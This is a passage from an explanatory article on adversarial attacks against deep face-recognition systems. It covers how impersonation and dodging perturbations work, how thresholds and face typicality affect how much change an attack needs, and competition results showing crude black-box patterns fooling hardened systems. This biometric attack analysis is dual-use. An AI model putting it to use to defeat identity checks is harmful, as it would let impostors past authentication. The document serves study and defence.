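# Why some faces are easier to attack in face recognition: typicality, distinctiveness and the size of the perturbation

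## How face recognition compares faces, and what an attack must change

Face recognition software identifies the person in a picture or checks whether two pictures show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks and border authorities use it to confirm identities, and surveillance systems use it to look for people in crowds. Nearly all current systems use deep neural networks, which learn from very large collections of pictures how to tell one person from another. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, trace a known weakness of these networks to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, who found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a picture could make an image network give a wrong answer. Researchers call the deliberate change a perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

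The size of the perturbation an attacker needs varies from face to face. One proposed reason is that some faces are more typical than others. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of how the software compares two faces.

### From a picture to a decision

A recognition network turns a cropped picture of a face into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers act as coordinates, so each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training adjusts the network so that pictures of the same person land close together and far from pictures of other people.

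Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to do this directly, with 128 numbers per face. They showed it pictures in threes: an anchor a, a second picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. Writing f for the network, the training aimed for

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

so that the stranger had to be farther away than the same person by a margin, here 0.2. Other networks learn to sort pictures among a fixed set of known people. Their users then discard the final layer, which only knows those people, and keep the output of the layer before it as the embedding. *ArcFace* (2018), a widely used design, belongs to this family and adds its margin to the angle between a picture's embedding and the centre that the network has learned for that person.

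Two measures of distance are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle θ between them, measured at the origin, and it ignores how far each embedding is from the origin. If a system first scales every embedding to length one, as FaceNet does, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so each measure can be calculated from the other. The squared distance then runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Without that scaling, the two measures can rank pairs of faces differently.

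Face recognition systems usually compare a new picture, the probe, with a template, the stored embedding of an enrolled person, rather than with a single old picture. They often average several pictures to make the template, which reduces the effect of variations in pose and lighting. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) built templates this way from up to 50 pictures per person, using the public VGG Face network and its dataset of 2,622 people. They compared every remaining test picture with every template. This gave 130,233 genuine scores, from comparing people with their own templates, and 341,340,693 impostor scores, from comparing them with other people's.

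Genuine distances are mostly small and impostor distances mostly large, but the two groups overlap, so someone has to choose a threshold, the distance below which the system treats two faces as the same person. The threshold is usually set by first fixing the false match rate, the share of impostor comparisons that the system wrongly accepts (some papers call it the false accept rate). The false non-match rate is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Rozsa and colleagues fixed the false match rate at 0.001, which gave thresholds of 630.46 for Euclidean distance and 0.1544 for cosine distance. The Euclidean threshold is so large because VGG Face embeddings do not have length one. Even at a rate of 0.001, roughly 341,000 of their impostor comparisons would have passed.

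Real deployments tend to be stricter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for logging in to government services. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups. NIST's test of one-to-one algorithms uses one in a million as its default, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. These rates apply to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own unaltered faces. NIST warns that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, and gives this as one reason to allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator.

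Everything so far describes verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system makes one comparison. In identification, the system searches all enrolled templates for the nearest, without a claimed identity. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) treated verification as a watch-list search with one name on the list. A longer list gives a stranger more chances to match. With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate of 0.001 per comparison, an unaltered stranger would match at least one template about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. For this reason, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports the rate of false identifications as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled.

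### What impersonation and dodging require

An attacker who alters a picture controls its embedding only through the pixels. How the embedding must change depends on the attacker's aim. Here, x is the original picture, η is the perturbation, D is the distance, δ is the threshold and t is a template.

- Impersonation needs D(f(x + η), t) < δ, where t belongs to a chosen other person. The embedding has to come inside the threshold of that person's template.
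- Dodging needs D(f(x + η), t) ≥ δ, where t is the template of the person in the picture. The embedding has to leave the threshold of its own template, and it does not matter where it ends up.

Many papers call dodging "evasion", but Vakhshiteh and colleagues use "evasion" for any attack on a finished system and define dodging as getting a face misidentified as any other face. Their definition of dodging suits identification. If a system always returns the nearest enrolled person, an attacker can escape only by moving closer to someone else, so the neighbouring faces matter. The definition of dodging in one-to-one verification doesn't involve neighbours, because a face could move outside its own match threshold without getting close to any other face.

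With a match threshold of δ, an impersonator who starts at distance d from the target must move the embedding by at least d − δ, and a dodger who starts at distance d from their own template must move it by at least δ − d. These minimums hold for plain distances and for angles, but not for squared distances. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, used a squared-distance threshold of 1.432 for its ArcFace model, which corresponds to an angle of about 73.5 degrees. Suppose a stranger's embedding is 85 degrees from the target template and a genuine probe is 45 degrees from its own. At that threshold, the impersonator must move the embedding by at least 11.5 degrees and the dodger by at least 28.5. Tightening the threshold to 50 degrees changes these minimums to 35 and 5 degrees.

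Whether dodging or impersonation is harder therefore depends on the threshold. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder, but with their strongest attack on networks they had full access to, dodging needed the larger median perturbation on 14 of 15 networks. They chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs, rather than to meet a strict false match rate. Such a lenient threshold would make impersonation easier, which may fully explain the result.

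### Measuring the size of the change

A natural measure of robustness is the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds. This is the distance from the original picture to the nearest picture on which the system's decision changes, measured between pixel values rather than embeddings. Yang and colleagues estimated it for each pair of faces by finding a perturbation that worked, then repeatedly halving the interval between a size that failed and a size that succeeded.

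The size of the perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest that would work, because a better attack might have found a smaller one. On the ArcFace model, the median for dodging was 1.09 with a simple one-step attack and 0.79 with the strongest one (as root mean square changes, on the usual scale of pixel values from 0 to 255). Comparisons between people are therefore safest when all the figures come from one attack with the same settings.

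We can measure the size of a perturbation in several ways. Let the picture have d pixel values, and let ηᵢ be the change to the i-th value.

- The L2 norm is √(Σ ηᵢ²), the ordinary length of the perturbation. It grows with the resolution of the picture.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |ηᵢ|.
- The root mean square error per pixel is the L2 norm divided by √d, which makes pictures of different resolution comparable. Yang and colleagues used this form because their networks take inputs of different sizes.

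A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If an attacker changes every value by 1, the L2 norm is 194, while the L-infinity norm and the root mean square error are both 1. If the attacker instead changes a single value by 100, the L2 and L-infinity norms are both 100, and the root mean square error is about 0.5. The second perturbation is therefore smaller by the L2 norm and root mean square error, but larger by the L-infinity norm.

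None of these measures matches what a person sees very well. Rotating a picture by one degree, for example, changes many pixel values but hardly changes how the picture looks. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) therefore proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. PASS first aligns the altered picture with the original to remove small shifts and rotations, then computes the structural similarity index, an older measure from research on image compression. This index compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two pictures in small windows, multiplies the three results and averages over the whole picture. A PASS of 1 means that the aligned pictures are identical, and a lower score means a more visible perturbation. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult did not set a threshold for visibility, since it may differ between networks and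 datasets, but *Facial Attributes* (2018) sets it at 0.95.

The pattern term in PASS depends on how much texture the original picture has. For a perturbation that is unrelated to the picture and has a standard deviation of 5, the pattern term is 0.995 where the pixel values in a window have a standard deviation of 50, but about 0.89 where they have a standard deviation of only 10. These figures ignore the constants that keep the formula from dividing by zero. The same pixel change therefore scores as more visible on a smooth, evenly lit photograph than on a busy one. If each person is represented by one photograph, a difference in PASS between two people could come partly from the photographs.

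### What the attacker knows

Most measurements of the smallest perturbation assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can use these to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the embedding closer to a chosen point or farther from it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the network and can only submit pictures and watch the results, or prepare the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. White-box measurements are the better guide to how vulnerable a face is on a given network, because a black-box attack can fail only because the substitute differs from the target.

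Black-box attacks are closer to what deployed systems face, and they still work. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), in which teams entered recognition systems meant to withstand attacks that the organisers had prepared on a substitute ArcFace model. On clean pictures the winning system had an equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) of 4.11%. Under attack this rose to 25.93%, and 30.84% of the attacks succeeded. The most effective attacks made crude, visible changes, such as a grid of black lines across the face, which fooled the winner in 71% of dodging attempts. Gradient-based attacks were less effective. The two methods that the organisers used for both dodging and impersonation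 succeeded against the winner in 14% and 41% of dodging attempts, and in 6% and 20% of impersonation attempts. Dodging was easier than impersonation here, unlike in the white-box medians of Yang and colleagues, but the two studies differ in both the attacker's access and the thresholds, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

Averages like these don't show how the results vary from face to face. In 2016, Rozsa, Günther and Boult noticed that some of the people they used as impersonators needed fainter perturbations than others. They argued that a face close to the average is naturally closer to other faces, so it takes only a small perturbation to pass for one of them, while a very characteristic face lies farther away and needs a stronger one.

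## Ways to measure how typical or distinctive a face is

Rozsa, Günther and Boult's explanation combines two properties of a face, its closeness to the average and its closeness to other people's faces. Psychologists had combined them 25 years earlier in a theory of how people remember faces. The two properties still need separate measures because a face can have one without the other.

### Face space

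*A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race* (Valentine, 1991) proposed that people store each face as a point in a space of many dimensions, where similar faces lie close together. The dimensions are whatever helps to tell faces apart. They could include the width of the face, the distance between the eyes and the person's age, but Valentine didn't specify which dimensions there are or how many. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) explains that he assumed faces follow a bell curve along every dimension, with the population average at the origin. Faces are therefore most densely packed near the origin, where typical faces lie, and less densely packed farther out, where distinctive faces lie.

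The theory came in two versions. In the norm-based version, the mind keeps an average face, the norm, and stores every other face as a direction and a distance from it. The direction identifies the person, and the distance measures how distinctive they look. In the exemplar-based version, the mind stores only individual faces, and a face is distinctive if few stored faces lie near it. The two versions rank faces in much the same way as long as faces become sparser farther from the average.

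Face space offered a single explanation for several findings about memory. Leah Light and colleagues found in 1979 that people remember unfamiliar faces better when the faces look unusual. Valentine and Bruce found in 1986 that people also recognise distinctive famous faces faster than typical ones. But people did better with typical faces when they had to tell faces from jumbled arrangements of features. This pattern makes sense if a typical face is a good example of a face but has many neighbours in face space that it can be confused with.

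People are also worse at recognising upside-down faces, and Valentine predicted that inverting a face would impair recognition more if the face was typical. A picture that is hard to read is harder to place accurately in the space, and in a crowded region a small error is more likely to put it nearest to the wrong person. His experiments, with both unfamiliar and famous faces, agreed with the prediction. He explained people's difficulty with faces of other ethnic groups in a similar way. People learn the dimensions that separate the faces around them, and those dimensions separate other faces less well, so those faces crowd together. Both versions predict that people should recognise caricatures more easily than accurate pictures, but the evidence for this is less settled. Some later experiments found no advantage for caricatures, or even a disadvantage.

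The account of upside-down faces has nearly the same form as the argument about attacks. In both, moving a face a short way from its proper position is enough to cause a mistake if its neighbours are close. But an encoding error moves the face in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions seldom leads towards any particular neighbour. An attacker with access to the network can choose the direction. The memory experiments therefore make the argument about attacks plausible, but they aren't evidence for it.

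They are not direct evidence of a dense centre either. Davidenko (2007) called this part of the theory a conjecture and said it is hard to test when experimenters don't control the faces they use. A further complication is that, mathematically, very few faces lie close to the average in a space with many dimensions.

Psychologists also haven't agreed on how to measure distance in face space. Ross, Hancock and Lewis found in 2010 that people had more trouble noticing a change along the line running out from the average face than a change of the same size at an angle to it. If plain Euclidean distance were the right measure, the two changes would be equally noticeable. Byatt and Rhodes had proposed a measure that takes direction into account, the cosine of the angle between two faces, measured at the norm, divided by the distance between them. With a recognition network this problem largely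 goes away, because the designers choose the distance and anyone with the embeddings can compute it. It is still unclear whether the network's distances are closely related to human judgements.

### How many faces make an average

Measuring a face's distance from the average requires an average built from a sample of the population. Bülthoff and Zhao (2021), in *Average Faces*, studied how such an average depends on the number of faces in it. They took three-dimensional scans of 320 Caucasian adults, half of them men, and built averages of 2 to 80 faces by averaging the position and colour of each of 70,000 points across the scans. Twenty-four participants then saw pairs of averages, shown at slightly different angles, and decided whether both showed the same person. Different averages in a pair had no original face in common but matched in sex and number of faces, and very nearly in age.

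Participants were almost perfect with averages of two faces. They did worse as the number of faces rose, but were still better than chance at 32 and fell to chance at 80. The measured difference between the images shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of faces in each average, as expected for any average of independent samples. Going from 2 faces to 80 makes the difference about 6.3 times smaller, and halving it again would take 320 faces.

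The same rule applies to embeddings. If the people in a sample are drawn independently from a population, the error in the position of the average is about 1/√n of the typical distance between a person and the average. The error is about 11% with 80 people, and would be about 2% with the 2,622 people in Rozsa and colleagues' dataset. A few thousand people are therefore plenty, provided they come from the right population. Bülthoff and Zhao used a deliberately uniform group. The average face of young Caucasian men differs from the average face of everyone who uses an airport, so anyone who calls a face typical needs to specify the population.

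The figure of 80 is tentative because only four averages of that size existed, two of each sex, and the trials always ran from easy to hard, so tiredness may have contributed to the last result. The experiment also tested averages, not real faces. Averaging many faces brings the results close together even if no real face near the centre has a close neighbour.

### Four measures

Suppose a system has enrolled N people, with templates t₁ to t_N. Let m be the mean of the templates, D the system's distance function and δ its match threshold. There are at least four reasonable ways to measure how typical person i is.

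- **Distance from the mean:** D(tᵢ, m). This is distinctiveness in the norm-based sense.
- **Mean distance to all others:** the sum of D(tᵢ, tⱼ) over every other person j, divided by N − 1.
- **Distance to the nearest other person:** the smallest value of D(tᵢ, tⱼ) over every other person j.
- **Number of others within the threshold:** how many other people j have D(tᵢ, tⱼ) < δ. This is close to the exemplar-based sense, with the match threshold marking what counts as near.

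Distance from the mean and mean distance to all others are almost the same measure. For squared Euclidean distances, the relation is exact:

mean of ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² over all others = N/(N − 1) × (‖tᵢ − m‖² + V)

V, the average squared distance of all the templates from m, is the same for everybody, so the two measures rank people in the same order. This is also true of cosine distance if all the templates have length one, because cosine distance is then half the squared Euclidean distance. With unsquared distances the orders can differ, though usually not by much.

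The nearest distance and the number within the threshold describe a face's surroundings, and neither is tied algebraically to the mean. The number is zero exactly when the nearest person is at or beyond the threshold. Both measures depend on who has enrolled. Adding people can shorten the nearest distance and raise the number within the threshold, but never the reverse, whereas the mean distance stabilizes as the sample grows. The number within the threshold also depends on the threshold itself. At the false match rate of 0.001 that Rozsa and colleagues used, each picture matched on average about 2.6 of the 2,621 templates that belonged to other people, but a few people could have had dozens of matches and most none.

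Which measure matters for an attack depends on what the attacker can choose. If the attacker has to impersonate a particular person, the distance to that person matters, and its average over randomly chosen targets is the mean distance to all others. An attacker who can impersonate anyone enrolled can pick the nearest person, so the nearest distance matters. The definition of dodging in one-to-one verification doesn't use any of the four measures.

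### Uniqueness scores

Biometrics researchers often want one number that says how well a system can tell a person from everybody else. Klare and Jain proposed such a number in 2012. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) gives the formula as

u = (S_max − μ) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_max, S_min and μ are the highest, lowest and mean similarity between one picture and pictures of other people. For a face that resembles many others, the mean lies close to the maximum and u is small. The formula uses impostor scores alone, so it takes no account of how much a person's own pictures vary.

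Balazia, Happy and colleagues (2021), in *How Unique Is a Face*, included that variation. They called a person unique if the distribution of their genuine distances, P_G, is well separated from the distribution of their impostor distances, P_I, and they measured the separation by relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P_G‖P_I) = Σ P_G(d) log [P_G(d) / P_I(d)]

The sum is over the possible distances d. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as more of the genuine distances take values that are rare among impostor distances.

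To avoid modelling the distributions, they estimated this quantity directly from embeddings. Let G be the pictures of one person and I the pictures of other people. For each picture g in G, let δ_g(I) be its mean Euclidean distance to the pictures in I, and let δ_g(G) be its mean distance to the person's other pictures. The estimate is

D̂ = average over g of log [δ_g(I) / δ_g(G)] + log [|I| / (|G| − 1)]

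The final term depends only on how many pictures there are. Balazia and colleagues removed it by randomly drawing r + 1 pictures of the person and r pictures of other people, which makes the term log(r/r), or zero. They repeated the draw enough times to include at least 100 pictures of other people in total, then averaged the results. For a whole dataset, they averaged D̂ over everyone in it and scaled the result to between 0 and 1 with U = 1/(1 + e^(−D̂)).

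If the logarithms are natural, U/(1 − U) is the typical ratio between a picture's mean distance to pictures of other people and its mean distance to other pictures of the same person. On a set of laboratory portraits of 40 people, the VGGFace network scored 0.671, a ratio of about 2. On film-related pictures of 10,347 people from the IMDb website, it scored 0.542, a ratio of about 1.18. Balazia and colleagues attributed the higher score to the laboratory set's small size and controlled conditions. The controlled conditions seem the more likely reason, because adding more randomly drawn strangers doesn't tend to reduce the mean distance to them. A person can also score high either because their own pictures are similar or because other people are far away, and the score alone can't be used to tell which.

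Balazia and colleagues noted that their own score barely falls when a person has a near-double. Suppose that half the people in a dataset of 100 are replaced by identical twins of the other half. Everyone's face should now be much less unique, but each twin is only one of 99 possible impostors, so they estimate that the divergence would keep about 99% of its value. They therefore added a second score, in which the impostor pictures all come from a single person, whichever one gives the lowest D̂.

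They tested both scores on photographs of 435 people taken at a festival for twins. With VGGFace, the original score was 0.559 and the closest-person score was 0.507, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.03. On the laboratory portraits, the original score was 0.671 and the closest-person score was 0.632. The closest-person score therefore responds to twins as its designers intended.

The estimator can also be negative, which a true relative entropy can't be. On the twins, the other five networks gave closest-person scores below 0.5, down to 0.449, which corresponds to a negative divergence. This means that pictures of the most similar other person were on average closer than other pictures of the same person. All five networks had been trained on general photographs of objects rather than faces, and the festival pictures ranged from full left to full right profile, so the networks may well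 have grouped the pictures by pose. It is safer to treat D̂ as a comparison of average distances than as a measurement of information.

Klare and Jain's formula behaves worse with twins, because it scores a person as more unique when their twin is added to the comparison set. The twin raises S_max but barely changes the mean and minimum. If the maximum, mean and minimum are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the formula gives 0.6. If a twin raises the maximum to 0.9, the formula gives 0.78.

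### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

An older approach sorts people by the kind of error they cause. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, defined four classes for systems that recognise speakers by voice, and other researchers later applied them to faces. Sheep are the ordinary users, for whom the system works well. Goats are hard to recognise and cause a disproportionate share of the false non-matches. Lambs are easy to imitate, so a randomly chosen person is unusually likely to be mistaken for one of them. Wolves are unusually likely to be mistaken for other people. In an impersonation experiment, the attackers act as wolves and the targets as lambs.

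The most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for about 75% of the missed recognitions. A speaker's rank as a goat had no apparent correlation with their rank as a lamb or a wolf, so being hard to recognise and being easy to confuse with others were separate traits, at least for voices on that system. Statistical tests rejected the idea that all speakers behave alike, but Doddington and colleagues expected a continuum rather than distinct types.

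Yager and Dunstone added four classes in 2010, based on genuine and impostor scores together. *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature* (Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti, 2016) summarises them in terms of similarity. Doves have high genuine and low impostor scores, which makes them the easiest users for a system. Worms have low genuine and high impostor scores and are the worst. Chameleons score high on both, so they match both themselves and other people, and phantoms score low on both. If the explanation by neighbours is right, a face close to the average with consistent pictures would be a chameleon. The labels are useful because they separate a person's resemblance to others from their resemblance to themselves.

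The animal labels are less useful as descriptions of people. Yager and Dunstone themselves warned that a person fits a label only in relation to a particular algorithm. Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti sorted the same 100 signers using two methods of comparing signatures. The method that compared overall features produced noticeably more worms and lambs, and fewer doves, than the one that matched signatures point by point.

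Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, went further and called the whole concept inconsistent. They ran 12 tests on one collection of iris images, using two encoding methods, three code sizes and two ways of setting the threshold, and picked out the most wolf-like and most goat-like template in each test. One template was the goat in eight of the 12 tests, but no template was the wolf in more than four. One person's left eye supplied the wolf in one test and the goat in two others. Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues also noted that if a comparison gives the same score in both directions, B passes as A whenever A passes as B, so calling one of them the wolf is a convention. Face systems avoid this problem only in part, by comparing a single picture with a template made from several.

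Looking only at the most extreme template is a harsh test, because the extreme of any ranking is its least stable part. The rest of the ranking could have changed less. But the number of others within the threshold depends on the settings, as the class of wolves does, and a result about "distinctive people" from one network may not carry over to another.

### Agreement across pictures and with human judgement

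A measure of how distinctive a person's face is should give similar results for different pictures of that person. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* tested Klare and Jain's formula on 198 people photographed in two sessions, against 2,242 others, with four recognition systems of the time. The distinctiveness scores from the two sessions correlated at between 0.43 and 0.68, even with sharp frontal pictures in both. Klare and Jain had reported correlations of at least 0.92 on police mug shots of 16,000 people. With heavy motion blur in the second session's pictures, the best system's correlation dropped from 0.68 to 0.13, and with surveillance-style side views it was 0.12 or less. The results are inconsistent partly because the formula depends on a single highest and a single lowest score from comparisons with other people.

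Modern networks with a simpler measure seem to give much more stable scores. *Exploring Facial Distinctiveness Through Deep Learning*, a conference abstract by Pilzak, Erbayav and colleagues (2025), used FaceNet to score 64 men and 64 women, each photographed in half-profile, in a lighter frontal view and in a darker frontal view. Each face's score was its total cosine distance to other faces, which gives the same ranking as the mean distance to all others. Scores from the different kinds of picture correlated at 0.88 to 0.96. This was probably an easier test than the one in 2013, which degraded one picture and left the comparison faces sharp and frontal.

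Agreement with people was much weaker. For men, the network's scores correlated with ratings of how common the face looked (0.31) and how typical it looked (0.27). For women, they correlated with ratings of memorability (0.34) and sociability (0.29). The abstract reports all four correlations as positive but does not give the direction of the rating scales, so a high rating for "typical" presumably meant atypical. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation, and with 64 faces the 95% interval around 0.31 is wide, from roughly 0.07 to 0.52. Different ratings correlated for men and women, which would be odd if they all reflected a single human sense of distinctiveness. The link is probably real but weak, and a face that looks ordinary to people may well have an unusual embedding.

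Guy and Yovel (2025), in *Identity-based face typicality influences the norm-based face space of face identity*, also a conference abstract, found a reason why human ratings might not behave like a single distance. One group of participants rated how much the faces of people they knew would stand out in a crowd, and another group did the same for people they did not know. A third group rated how typical each picture was of the person in it. Familiar and unfamiliar raters broadly agreed, but people who knew the person judged a picture more distinctive when it was typical of that person, beyond what the unfamiliar raters' judgements could explain.

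"Typical" can describe a person relative to a population or a picture relative to the person it shows. A template averaged over many pictures mostly captures the person's place in the population, while a template from a single picture also reflects how typical that picture is of the person. If an experiment represents each person by one photograph, an unflattering or badly lit picture of a distinctive person could land in a crowded part of the face space, and the experimenters would attribute a small perturbation to the wrong kind of face.

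### An unusual face with an identical twin

Identical twins are a good test of all these measures, because a person can look quite unlike the rest of the population and still have a twin who looks almost the same. In *Double Trouble*, Paone, Flynn and colleagues (2014) assembled 17,486 same-day images of 126 pairs of identical twins to test how well face recognition can tell them apart.

In an invented example, a system has enrolled 1,000 people, whose average squared distance from the mean template is 1. One woman with an unusual face is 1.5 from the mean. Her nearest neighbour is 1.2 away, and the match threshold is 0.8. Her identical twin then enrols, at a distance of 0.3 from her.

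| Measure | Before the twin enrols | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 1.500 | changes by less than 0.002 |
| Mean squared distance to all others | 3.253 | 3.250 |
| Distance to the nearest other person | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Number of others within the threshold | 0 | 1 |

She is still one of the most distinctive people in the system by distance from the mean, but she has become one of the least distinctive by distance to the nearest person. Balazia and colleagues' original score would hardly change, while their closest-person score would fall towards 0.5. Doddington and colleagues looked at both the highest and the average impostor score, and only the highest would change much, so whether she now counts as a lamb depends on which of the two is used.

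If the woman can choose whom to impersonate, she needs no perturbation, because she already matches her twin. If she has to impersonate a randomly chosen stranger, the twin makes practically no difference, and her distance from the mean is a fair guide to how far her embedding has to move. An experiment that lets attackers choose the easiest target and one that assigns targets at random could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same face.

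Rozsa, Günther and Boult's argument only requires that faces near the average usually have closer neighbours, so twins don't refute it. But this is an empirical claim about how embeddings are spread out, and it can't be established from the definition of an average or from a score built from average distances.

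## Are faces near the average closer to other faces?

A face near the average of a population always has a smaller average squared distance to the other members than a face farther from the average, however the population is spread out. But an attacker has to get within a threshold distance of somebody, and whether typical faces have more people that close depends on how the embeddings are spread out.

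### The average distance to other people

Let x be one person's embedding, Y the embedding of a person drawn at random from the population, and m the population mean. The difference x − Y equals (x − m) − (Y − m), and its squared length is

‖x − Y‖² = ‖x − m‖² + ‖Y − m‖² − 2(x − m)·(Y − m)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Now take the average over everyone Y could be. The term ‖x − m‖² stays as it is. The term ‖Y − m‖² becomes V, the average squared distance of the population from its own mean, also known as the total variance. The last term disappears, because deviations from a mean average to zero. This leaves the relation given earlier, without the factor N/(N − 1), which came from leaving each person out of their own average:

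average of ‖x − Y‖² = ‖x − m‖² + V

The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve, a particular number of dimensions or the absence of clusters.

Let V be the average squared distance ‖x − m‖² between a face x and the mean m. A face exactly at the mean then has an average squared distance of V to other faces. For a randomly chosen face the average is 2V, because its own squared distance from the mean adds another V on average. After taking square roots, a face at the mean is about 29% closer to other faces than a random face is, and no face can be closer than that.

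The distance between two faces is the same in both directions, so this reasoning applies equally to attackers and targets. Rozsa, Günther and Boult used it to explain differences between impersonators, but it also implies that a typical face should be easier to impersonate. An experiment that compares only attackers therefore tests only half of the prediction.

A face can have a small average distance to other faces and still have no close neighbours. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10, and one more person sits at the centre. The central person is 10 away from everybody, which gives an average squared distance of 100. Each person on the circle has an average squared distance of about 200, but their nearest neighbours are only 0.06 away. At a threshold of 1, the central person matches nobody, despite being the most typical, and everyone else matches 30 people.

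### The typicality paradox

When faces vary on many dimensions, almost none are near the centre of the population. Burton and Vokey (1998) reached this conclusion in *The Face-Space Typicality Paradox* by considering a puzzle about typicality ratings. According to Valentine and colleagues, the ratings follow a bell curve, with most faces judged moderately typical and few judged very typical or very distinctive. Drawings of face space usually show two dimensions, with a dense cloud of typical faces in the middle and a few distinctive ones around the edge. If those drawings were accurate, most faces should get ratings at the typical end of the scale, which researchers very rarely find.

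Burton and Vokey showed that a normal distribution in many dimensions predicts this pattern. To be close to the average overall, a face has to be close on nearly every dimension at once, which becomes less likely with each dimension added. Valentine and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why very attractive people are rare even though blends of many faces look strikingly attractive, as few real faces are average in every respect.

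Lewis, Mo and colleagues (2014), in *Probable and Improbable Faces*, quoted and rejected the claim in Valentine's *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition* (2000) that many typical faces would lie relatively close to the centre even in a space with many dimensions. They drew 1,000 random points from a normal distribution with 100 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every point was more than six units from the mean. They also used synthetic faces described by 181 numbers to show what the empty region near the mean looks like. A straight path between two faces on opposite sides of the space passed near the mean, and the faces along it looked ghostly and lacked detail. When the path went around the outside instead, the faces stayed distinctive.

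Valentine and colleagues accept that few faces lie near the centre, but reply that density is still highest at the centre, so the predictions about distinctiveness hold. Both points are correct, because density is the number of people per unit of volume, and there is hardly any volume near the centre. With 128 independent dimensions of equal variance, moving halfway to the centre from where most people are raises the density by a factor of about 7 × 10²⁰. But a ball of half the radius has only about 1/(3 × 10³⁸) of the volume, so it contains almost no people despite the higher density.

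How much this matters for people depends on how many dimensions they use to represent faces. Pincus and Suchow argue in *An empirical estimate of the dimensionality of face space* that the number is low. They note that everyone has many unrelated people who look similar to them, and that such strong resemblance can't exist in a space with many dimensions, where even nearest neighbours are far apart. If they are right, the paradox is milder for people than for software, whose embeddings usually have more than a hundred dimensions.

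The paradox means that hardly anyone is typical in the sense of being near the mean. This doesn't refute the argument about attacks, but it does mean that the useful comparison is between people somewhat closer to the mean than usual and people somewhat farther away.

### An example with 128 dimensions

Suppose embeddings have 128 independent dimensions, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. FaceNet also uses 128 numbers, but it scales its embeddings to length one, so this isn't a model of FaceNet.

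The total variance V is 128. People's distances from the mean average about 11.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.71. Take a typical face two standard deviations closer than usual, at 9.9, and a distinctive face two standard deviations farther out, at 12.7. About 95% of people lie between them. From the formula above, the root mean square distance to other people is

- √(9.9² + 128) ≈ 15.0 for the typical face
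- √(12.7² + 128) ≈ 17.0 for the distinctive face

These distances differ by only 13%, even though the two faces come from near opposite ends of the population. But an impersonator only has to cover the part of the distance outside the match threshold. A threshold of 10 leaves 5.0 to cover for the typical face and 7.0 for the distinctive face, which is 40% more.

The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 10 is extremely strict for this population, since only about one pair of strangers in 20 billion would match. The table also includes two thresholds closer to those in use.

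| Threshold | False match rate | Left to cover, typical face | Left to cover, distinctive face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 1 in 20 billion | 5.0 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 11.5 | 1 in a million | 3.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| 13.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100% |

The gap between the two faces is always 2.0, but a more lenient threshold shortens the distance an attack has to cover, so the gap is a larger share of that distance. If typicality affects impersonation, the effect should be easiest to see at lenient thresholds, such as one set at the false match rate of 0.001 that Rozsa and colleagues used.

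The number of dimensions matters as well. If we repeat the calculation with 10 dimensions, the root mean square distances of the two faces are 53% apart. With 512 dimensions they are 6% apart. The length of an embedding doesn't settle which of these figures is closer to the truth, because in a real network some coordinates vary together and others hardly vary at all. For a normal distribution, the number that counts is

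D = V² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the population's principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary independently. If all the variances are equal, D is simply the number of dimensions. If a few directions account for most of the variation, D can be much smaller. An embedding with 512 coordinates but a D of 30 would put the two faces about 30% apart, so typicality would matter a good deal more than the length of the embedding suggests.

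### Close neighbours

So far the target has been a random person, but an attacker who can choose among the people enrolled will look for a close one. The two faces differ much more in how many close neighbours they have than in their distance to a random person.

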